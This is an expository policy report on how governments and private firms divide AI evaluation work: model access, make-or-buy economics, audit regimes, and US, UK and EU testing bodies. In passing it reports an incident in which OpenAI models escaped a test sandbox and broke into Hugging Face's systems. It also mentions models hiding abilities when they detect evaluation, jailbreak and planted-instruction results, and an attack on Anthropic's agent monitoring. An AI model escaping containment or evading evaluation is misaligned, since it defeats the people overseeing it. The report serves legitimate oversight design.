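# Public and private roles in AI evaluation and safety infrastructure

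## What AI evaluation requires and who can supply it

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. In an audit, someone judges a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test their own models and invite outsiders to do some of the testing. Governments take an interest because a capable model might help a user attack a computer network or make a weapon, and because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else.

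Testing such a model requires a skilled tester and "evaluation infrastructure", the term *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses for computing power, access to the model, test questions, software for running and scoring the test, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep these available. Private companies control most of this infrastructure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as reliant on the goodwill of a few frontier developers, who largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public is told.

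A government that wants more testing, or more trustworthy testing, can build the infrastructure and run tests with its own staff, which is called direct provision. It can also enable private bodies to do the work through money, tools, rules, licences or negotiated access. It can combine both approaches within a single test, because a test contains several separable jobs.

### One test from start to finish

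A company might be two months from releasing a new model when someone wants to know whether the model would help a person with little training in biology make a dangerous pathogen.

Evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and at which steps an AI model would make a difference. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that evaluators must turn this description into specific questions that a test could plausibly answer. This takes scarce expertise, such as virology for biological risks, and sometimes classified information. But much biological-risk testing requires no security clearance, because a test can measure something less sensitive, such as how well the model troubleshoots laboratory methods.

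Then someone designs the test. It could be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule; red-teaming, in which specialists try to coax harmful answers out of the model; or an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people with a relevant task. Designers need subject specialists to write the questions and engineers to write the software, which often includes "scaffolding", the code and tools that let a model work through many steps. Thurnherr and colleagues expect an uplift study to be fairly cheap to design. Running one costs more, because someone has to recruit and supervise participants.

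Before release, only the developer can grant access to the model. The evaluator needs the right version, a contract, help from the company's staff, and enough time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both Anthropic models, had about one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can use public benchmarks and basic prompting, but they usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. A longer window can delay the release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the public gets a different version from the one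 evaluated.

Running the test takes computing power and engineers' time. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues note in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that even a benchmark may take substantial effort, because somebody must format the data and connect the benchmark software to the model. The pathogen test also needs secure storage, since its transcripts may contain hazardous instructions.

Next, someone has to judge what the score means. A model that gave no useful help may have lacked the knowledge or refused to share it. To tell which, the evaluator needs information from the developer about the training data, the tools and safeguards that the released product will have, and the company's own test results. Companies can share this information in full or only give assurances about it. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's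 internal results. Any verdict also soon goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues hold that an updated version of a model needs a new review.

Finally, somebody must have the authority to release the model, delay it or add safeguards, and an evaluator who can only publish lacks that authority. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that each developer make a senior employee accountable for its response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, where other mechanisms have failed, to a government body.

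### Three levels of model access

Black-box access lets an evaluator ask the model questions and read its outputs. In their taxonomy of access, Charnock and colleagues still call it black-box when the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. They also count access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, as black-box. Both would help the pathogen test a good deal, because they let the evaluator tell whether a model is refusing or is unable to answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all showed evaluators raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models.

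Black-box testing can easily miss rare behaviour because nobody can try every input. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Grey-box access adds some internal information. It may include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. With these, the evaluator in the example could estimate the likelihood of that answer without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Sharing log-probabilities is a risk for the developer, because an evaluator can use them to infer details of the model's size and architecture.

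White-box access lets evaluators examine all of a model's internal workings, including its internal states and the signals that steer its training. Evaluators can then alter those states and sometimes find dangerous capabilities that questioning alone would not reveal. This access also carries the greatest security risk. At worst, someone could use it to recover the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on the system indirectly without copying its weights. Developers can provide this through a controlled interface or by hosting evaluators on their premises.

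Access to a company is separate from access to its models. In October 2026, six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices with internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still withholds model architecture by default because it fears leaks to other companies that the evaluators may work for. Evaluators working inside a developer's office can therefore lack facts that a white-box test would expose.

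### Safety infrastructure beyond the test

Incident reporting records the problems that occur despite testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Access agreements signed before the incident and a shared record of incidents across companies would have helped. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists contribution to an incident database among the things an audit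 should check.

Secure computing facilities let outsiders study sensitive systems without taking anything away. They range from a supervised room on the developer's site to secure enclaves, which are protected hardware that can run a computation without exposing the data inside. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

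Shared safety research is the third component. It covers test methods, common software and repeated experiments that evaluators use to check whether a test measures what it is meant to. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software toolkit for building and running evaluations.

### The suppliers

Developers' own teams have the closest access to the product and know it best. NTIA judged in 2024 that developers' evaluations were more mature than independent ones.

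Most specialist outside evaluators are small non-profits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. It names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risk. METR has both tested models and audited claims. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report, then revised the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

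Commercial firms have entered AI evaluation more recently. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards. It also said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Scale AI built a chemistry-risk benchmark called DualChem with the US government's institute, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

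Universities contribute methods, subject specialists and replication, often with grant funding. Government AI institutes employ public staff to test models. The best known are UK AISI and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

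### Five roles

AI evaluation involves five roles: paying for the evaluation, building the test and its tools, running the test, judging the result, and overseeing the evaluator to check that it is competent and independent. Arguments over whether evaluation should be "public" or "private" often conflate these roles. Either sector can fill any of them, though private oversight is still mostly an idea.

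| Role | Public example | Private example |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | The US government's $10 million a year for CAISSI, which ABC News reports | The investment that Anthropic and Accenture plan |
| Building | UK AISI's Inspect toolkit, which Thurnherr and colleagues cite as a model | Scale AI's DualChem, which FedScoop describes |
| Running | UK AISI's pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Charnock and colleagues mention | METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe |
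| Judging | Public bodies' verdicts in US nuclear cybersecurity audits, a case in Stein and colleagues | The review of Anthropic's risk report by METR |
| Overseeing | California's new power to designate independent verification organisations (private bodies that check AI systems), which Kalkar and colleagues set out | A standalone institution outside government, an option that Kalkar and colleagues allow |

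If each of the five roles can be public or private, there are 32 possible arrangements, and more if a role is shared. For example, a company built DualChem with a government partner. The US regime for radio-frequency devices is only partly private, since private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies judge only the auditors.

Public bodies can also split the roles among themselves. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, staff of Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling its computing power, data, funding and model access gained partial independence at most.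 The sample is small, but the finding also applies to rich countries in one respect, because a pre-release test of a closed model requires the developer to grant access, whoever holds the five roles.

### Why a market alone may supply too little

Developers already buy evaluations that no law requires, so the market supplies some. Economists would expect the market to supply too few, for three reasons.

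One reason a developer may buy too little testing is external harm, meaning harm to outsiders. In an invented example, a test costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. The test is worth $22 million to society as a whole but only $2 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't buy it. Liability law or the fear of scandal can narrow that gap by making the developer bear more of the loss. The actual size of the gap is unclear. Stein and colleagues describe the scale of external harm from advanced AI as debated, with scenarios from low to catastrophic.

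Evaluation also produces public goods, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Once UK AISI had published Inspect, any evaluator could use it. If one company pays to discover that a common safeguard fails and publishes the finding, its rivals can fix their own safeguards without paying for the research. Each company therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay. The argument is weaker for a confidential report on a single product, which a firm can sell to the developer. But the many businesses that build on other companies' models can't see such a report. They need to know how a model will behave in their own setting, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that they rarely have the information from developers that they need to find out.

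Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. A developer that judges its own model stands to gain from a good result. An outside evaluator can have a milder conflict, since it may soften its findings to keep a client. Anthropic accepts part of this point and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Outside scrutiny also has a drawback, however. Industry groups told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments.

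Government evaluators avoid the commercial conflict of interest but can face a political one. CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, that relied on two unnamed former officials. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research.

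## Deciding which tasks government should do itself

A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid can have its own staff test the model or hire a firm to do it. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision and have studied it for prisons, schools and rubbish collection. The choice matters mainly because contracts don't specify everything the government wants. If they did, a firm and a public employee would follow the same instructions. The case for keeping a job in-house therefore depends largely on what the contract would leave out.

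### What a contract cannot specify

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, analyzed what happens when a contract leaves some decisions open, using prisons as their main case. A prison contract can fix the price and some of the services, but nobody can list in advance every way a manager might save money on guards or make the building safer. Whoever owns the prison makes the decisions the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this power "residual control rights", and Hart and his co-authors treat who holds it as the basic difference between public and private provision.

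The manager may be a private contractor or a public employee. Either can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Working on quality adds β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs. For a basic service that is worth B₀ and costs C₀:

- Benefit to society: B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)
- Manager's cost, before counting effort: C = C₀ − c(e)

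The government and the manager can both see these amounts, but neither can prove them to a court, so no contract can reward them. The two sides bargain afterwards and split any gain equally.

A contractor can cut costs without the government's approval and keeps the whole saving. The contractor must bargain with the government to be paid for better quality, and so keeps only half of that gain. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, and the government could replace the employee and still use part of the idea. The employee therefore bargains only over λ, the share of the idea's value that the government would lose by replacing the employee. The contractor and the employee each add effort until another dollar of effort earns them only a dollar. In the table, a prime mark means the extra return from a little more effort.

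| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too much because it doesn't account for b′(e), the resulting damage to quality. It also does too little to improve quality, but usually more than the government employee, who gains little from either cutting costs or improving quality.

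The better arrangement depends on how much quality is lost for each dollar saved. In a hypothetical example, effort worth x thousand dollars yields 10√x thousand dollars, either in savings or in better quality, and λ is one half. The contractor puts $25,000 of effort into cutting costs and saves $50,000, however much quality is lost.

| Quality lost for each $1 saved | Net gain to society with a contractor | Net gain to society with a public employee |
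|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $33,800 | $17,900 |
| $0.60 | $13,800 | $12,700 |
| $0.80 | $3,800 | $11,400 |

With these numbers the contractor is the better choice until each saved dollar costs about 63 cents of quality.

A contract for an AI test can specify the benchmark, the number of attempts and the deadline, but not easily how hard the testers try to draw out an ability. A firm testing whether a model can help with power-grid attacks could spend weeks building scaffolding, or it could send a few hundred plain prompts and report that the model failed. A weak test of a dangerous model can therefore produce the same report as a good test of a safe one. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can at least see the quality it is getting, but here it may not be able to. That also weakens the contractor's reason to improve the test, since the government will not pay extra for an improvement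 it can't recognise. Fixed benchmark runs are easier to check, because a second laboratory with access to the same model can repeat the work and catch a careless result. The theory therefore favours contracting out benchmark runs and keeping open-ended attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour closer to government.

Hart and colleagues stress that ownership and competition are separate. A government could have two public teams test the same model, and a private evaluator could have no rivals. Hart and colleagues expect competition between contractors to strengthen the case for private provision in most circumstances. In *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer goes further and generally prefers private ownership wherever incentives to innovate and contain costs must be strong. The need for new methods in AI testing supports private ownership on this view, but his argument also relies on contracts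 and regulation to protect social goals, and those are weakest where test quality is hard to see.

Economists also dispute why public employees have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* rejects the assumption that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. It attributes the weak incentives to managers' lack of control rights and to softer budget limits in the public sector. If this is right, job security alone would do little to make a government institute more inventive.

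### Who should own a shared test

The private prison contractor in Hart's model cares about money and not about prisoners. Some AI evaluators are non-profits that care a great deal about the result of their work, which can change whether government should do the evaluations itself.

Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, give the example of a school. A government agency could improve it at a cost of 2, but values the improvement at only 1. A charity values the same improvement at 5 and has money, but can't do the work. Again, no contract can specify the improvement.

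Suppose the agency owns the school. Once it has made the improvement, it will continue with it whether or not the charity pays, so the charity pays nothing. The agency expects to lose 1 and therefore doesn't make the improvement. If the charity owns the school, it can exclude the agency, but the improvement is worth nothing to anyone without the agency's continued help, so the two have to negotiate. They split the total value of 6 equally. The agency's share of 3 is more than the 2 it spends, so it makes the improvement.

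Besley and Ghatak show more generally that whoever values a public good most should own it, even if someone else has the skills to build it, and including when both sides invest. A set of biology tests that many evaluators can use could reasonably count as a public good. A developer may have the best engineers to build the tests, while a public institute is responsible for everyone a pathogen might harm. On this reasoning, the institute should own the tests and let the developer's engineers work on them.

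However, the party that cares most need not be the government. In the school example, it is the charity. A biosecurity non-profit might value a rigorous test more than a ministry that wants its national AI company to grow. The argument also covers only public goods, so it hardly applies to a confidential report on one model. And it fails if the owner can easily hand the project over later, because the agency in the example would expect the charity to do so and would again refuse to invest.

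### Three steps drawn from nine inspection regimes

An official can't work out from either theory which AI tests are critical enough to keep in-house. Stein and colleagues looked for an answer in nine existing regimes and recorded who develops each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio-frequency devices, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

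Stein and colleagues derived a three-step decision procedure from these cases. An official first assesses how critical the audit is, based on how badly outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. A public body, or an evaluator it appoints, must conduct any critical audit. They would let the company choose the evaluator only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardized.

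Next, the official considers efficiency by asking who has the staff, skills and access for the task, or could get them soonest. Private evaluators have an advantage when many audits are needed, as long as the audits don't require sensitive information. Finally, the official matches the task to an evaluator from a public body, a private body that the government appoints, a private body that the developer selects, or the developer itself.

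Stein and colleagues compared the regimes by rating each one low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors: the four parts of criticality, market concentration, the rarity of the skills involved, and public attention. When they couldn't measure something directly, they used rough proxies, such as salaries for the rarity of skills, the length of technical standards for uncertainty, and Google News results for public attention. In the table below, the published average covers all seven factors, and the criticality column averages only the four criticality ratings from their appendix.

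| Regime | Published average | Criticality only | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Defence-contractor cybersecurity | 1.86 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | 1.75 | 7 |
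| Company accounts | 1.43 | 1.50 | 8 |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 | 1.50 | 9 |

Aviation and radio devices show the contrast most clearly. Certifying an aircraft requires inspections and trials under real conditions, and the technical information is subject to export controls. US officials play a large part in writing the rules, gathering the evidence and deciding whether an aircraft passes. Private auditors test and judge radio devices because these devices can do much less harm, a laboratory can test them without extensive trials, and there are far too many kinds for one agency to examine.

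The scores may understate the gap between the two. The appendix rates radio devices "high" on sensitive information, but the stated reason mentions avionics and repeats the aviation entry, so this looks like a copying error. The main text treats information about radio devices as less sensitive. A "low" rating would reduce their published average to 1.14.

The three most critical regimes also have the most public involvement, but the pattern is weaker in the middle of the table. Three regimes share a criticality score of 1.75 but rank fourth, fifth and seventh in public involvement, while power grids score higher than all three and rank sixth. Market concentration explains part of this spread. The decimals also deserve little weight, because the published figures for nuclear cybersecurity and securities ratings don't match the averages of their individual ratings, which are 2.57 and 1.57.

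### The split for AI, and its limits

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI model tests that concern critical risks, need grey- or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. They suggest mixed teams of officials, government-appointed outside experts, and senior staff from the developer. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and some black-box work, such as benchmarks, to a private market under public supervision. Governance and security auditors can borrow mature methods from other industries, and competition might improve the benchmarks.

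The level of access a test requires is only a rough guide to how critical the test is. Testing a "helpful-only" model counts as black-box work, yet the model's answers about pathogens could be far more hazardous than the findings of a white-box study of why a model makes arithmetic mistakes. An official who sorted tests by access alone would leave the pathogen test to the open market and keep the arithmetic study in-house.

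Stein and colleagues say that their study describes who audits and does not measure whether the audits work. Following earlier work on the economics of organisations, they assume that a regime performs well when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. They also acknowledge that politics and historical accident shaped the nine regimes. A regime can therefore match the pattern and still fail. Aviation ranks second for public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification by a manufacturer under commercial pressure.

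The scores also don't establish how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues scored advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that runs from below their score for power grids to above their score for nuclear cybersecurity. They wrote in 2024, when the national risk register they relied on had no entry for AI. Scorers now have more evidence from incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but these incidents concern computer security and reveal little about biological risk. An official who accepts the three-step logic but thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely could still leave most testing to private firms.

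### Choosing who builds a test

Thurnherr and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is who should develop an evaluation, leaving aside who later runs it. Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria in their abstract, though the text numbers only eight. Half of those concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is, such as virology
- whether the work needs classified information and security clearances
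- how urgently somebody needs the test
- how well the builder's incentives fit with preventing the harm

The others concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs
- how much the test costs to develop
- how rare the technical skills are
- how easily an outsider can verify that the test works

An official first finds out who could build the test, then chooses among the candidates by speed and independence. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the official asks whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how long that would take. This is the same gap as in the prison contract. A developer can safely build a test that others can check, even though it would like its own model to pass. Where harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would let urgency override other considerations and give the job to whoever can finish first.

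They work through three examples.

| Test | What the builder needs | Who should build it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons | Possibly classified data, government weapons experts, and de facto white-box access | Government institutes, in-house |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons with unclassified information | Biologists and human participants, but little access to the model | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers under a legal duty |
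| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, tested from outside | Security specialists, who work both inside and outside government, and black-box access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers under a legal duty |

The bioweapons test is a task for government because only government can readily combine the secret data, the experts and secure handling. Some private staff hold clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and for the most sensitive material it is impossible. Deep access to the model also matters because it gives testers more ways to attack the model and more certainty about the result.

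The study of unclassified help might recruit people with little biology training, give some of them the model, and compare how well each group completes a harmless laboratory task. The potential harm is as great as in the bioweapons example, but nobody needs state secrets to design the study. Few people know how to design biosecurity tests, and a model could help in many ways. Funding several research groups covers more of those ways and lets the groups check each other's findings.

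Plenty of expertise on cyberattacks already exists outside government, and most of the information is unclassified. Black-box access is enough to build cyberattack tests unless the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Attackers could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testers would need to be able to retrain it too. Thurnherr and colleagues add that weights can leak, so in some cases evaluators should treat a closed model as if it were open.

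All three tests address severe harm, so severity alone doesn't decide who should build a test. In these examples, the choice depends on secrecy and access. This gives private groups a larger role than a quick reading of the three-step logic would suggest, since that logic treats severe harm as a reason for public control. The two approaches are compatible if government keeps a part in running and judging tests that others build. Building a test isn't always easy to separate from running and judging it, however. Some methods require repeated attempts on the model being tested, so the builder needs as much access as the person who runs the test. Whoever interprets the score may also need to know in detail how the builder developed the questions.

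### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most frontier AI auditing, with public oversight. Besides testing models, independent auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and examine its internal use of AI, its information security and its decision-making. They would have access to staff and confidential records.

They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

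Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards, accredit or supervise auditors, and punish negligent work. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The two sides of this dispute overlap. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote all three papers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might expect more work under the system the paper proposes. All three papers accept that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves, and all favor a private market with some public supervision. They disagree about tests of critical risks that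 need deep access to a model. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in these tests, while Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors the main role and the access it requires, for three reasons.

#### Expertise

Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand frontier models. CAISI's small budget makes this plausible for the United States. But UK AISI has far more money, and Brundage and colleagues also credit both institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies in other fields have built the skills they needed despite competing with private employers, although such bodies may lack niche expertise in new methods.

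Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing in the full sense does not yet exist, so comparing it with public institutes, whose weaknesses are already known, risks being unfair to governments. Their argument is strongest for audits of whole companies, which need accountants, security specialists and corporate governance experts as well as machine-learning engineers, and weakest for weapons tests, where government already has much of the relevant expertise.

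#### Speed

Private evaluators can probably change methods and add staff faster than government ones. Hart's model supports this, because in it the contractor has more to gain from a new idea. Stein and colleagues largely agree that public resources are less flexible, and suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts under standing agreements so that an institute can call on them without new bidding.

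However, faster hiring doesn't help if something else causes the delay. If a developer gives evaluators only a week with a model, a private firm can't do much more in that time than a public institute. A contractor can also work faster by cutting the hidden parts of the work, as the prison model predicts. Speed is therefore a good argument for using private firms to develop new tests and to cope with a sudden rise in the number of models. It is a less persuasive argument for using them to run a single high-stakes test before a release, where a rushed result could be worse than a late one.

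#### Concentration of power

Brundage and colleagues point out that governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and make national security policy. Giving them most of the auditing as well would put a great deal of power in one place. The basic version of Hart's model leaves out this concern because it assumes that the government's goals match society's. Hart and his co-authors relax that assumption only later, when they consider corruption and patronage.

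The reported link between CAISI and a White House office makes the worry realistic. A private auditor with its own income and the right to publish could contradict a government that wanted a favourable or damaging verdict.

Having private auditors run the tests only partly solves the problem, because a government that can withdraw an auditor's licence still has power over that auditor. It has more power when tests use classified data, because it also decides who gets a clearance. Private auditors can also depend too much on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could face the same danger, since there are only a few frontier developers. The argument therefore supports having more than one kind of evaluator better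 than it supports taking government out of testing.

#### The contested middle

For these reasons, government should run the bioweapons test and the market should provide the routine benchmark. Harder cases fall between the two, such as a test of whether a model hides its abilities when it recognises an evaluation. This test needs no state secrets, and much of the expertise is in the private sector. But it may need white-box access, and if testers find no hidden abilities, they can't tell whether there are none or the search missed them.

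A mixed team seems best here, with private specialists doing much of the technical work and a public institute controlling the design and making the final judgment. The government could also make the quality of the work easier to see by asking a developer to train a model with a secret ability, giving that model to several evaluators, and counting how many find it. An evaluator that regularly found planted abilities would deserve some trust when testing real models, and a contract could pay evaluators for finding them. Each improvement of this kind would weaken the case for the government running the test itself.

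## Government institutes that test models themselves

A government needs access to a model before its own staff can test it for bioweapons risks. The United States and the United Kingdom depend on developers agreeing to provide access, while the European Union can require it by law. Their public testing bodies also differ in their budgets, what they disclose to the public and how easily politicians can interfere.

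### The American centre and its agreements

The US centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its main work as largely unchanged, however. CAISI tests whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

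No law requires developers to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. By also testing the normal version, CAISI can separately measure what information a model can provide and how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

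The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions that draw on secret information about weapons. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, so it doesn't need its own specialist in every weapon. Evaluators from across government may join the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

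By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This total is hard to interpret because NIST announced it without saying how long or thorough the evaluations were, and an evaluation could mean an afternoon of benchmark runs or several weeks of determined attacks. NIST also did not report how often developers changed a model because of CAISI's findings, which would be better evidence that the testing works.

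NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports one evaluation that CAISI did publish, a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

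DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. The government also had a political reason to publish the results. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be sound. A test that embarrassed an American company would need that company's cooperation and would not offer officials the same political benefit.

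### The British institute

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal right to demand a model, so it also negotiates access with each company. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one.

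The institute's budget pays for building tests and software in advance, but the institute can't use it to make a developer extend a short access window, such as the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

UK AISI publishes research, software and many of its findings, but withholds details that could help an attacker. A permanent team can track how safeguards change, as UK AISI did in its December 2025 trends report. Its specialists tried to find a "universal" jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The newer safeguards were much stronger, but the specialists still got past them. This comparison requires the same team to attack successive models with similar skill and effort, which a developer that tests only its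 own products would struggle to arrange.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model when the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel.

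The Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must explain why it wants access and set a deadline. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

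These powers suit an investigation better than a routine check before each release. The Commission can evaluate a model only if one of the Act's two grounds applies, and it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The powers are too new to have much of a record, so it is unclear how quickly the Commission could assemble a capable team or how hard companies would resist.

### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

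| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with each company | Agreement with each company | AI Act |
| Usual occasion | Before or after release | Before or after release | Doubt about compliance, or a possible systemic risk |
| Who tests | CAISSI, with experts from other agencies | UK AISI | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Penalty for refusing | None in law | None in law | A fine |

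Officials can negotiate voluntary agreements without waiting for a legislature, and a willing company can lend engineers and supply an unusual version of the model. A company may also talk more openly to a tester that can't fine it.

The weakness of voluntary testing is that a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result. If four developers have safe models and a fifth suspects that its new model could help someone build a weapon, a voluntary scheme might test only the other four. High participation in ordinary times is little evidence that a company would agree to a test that threatened a valuable release.

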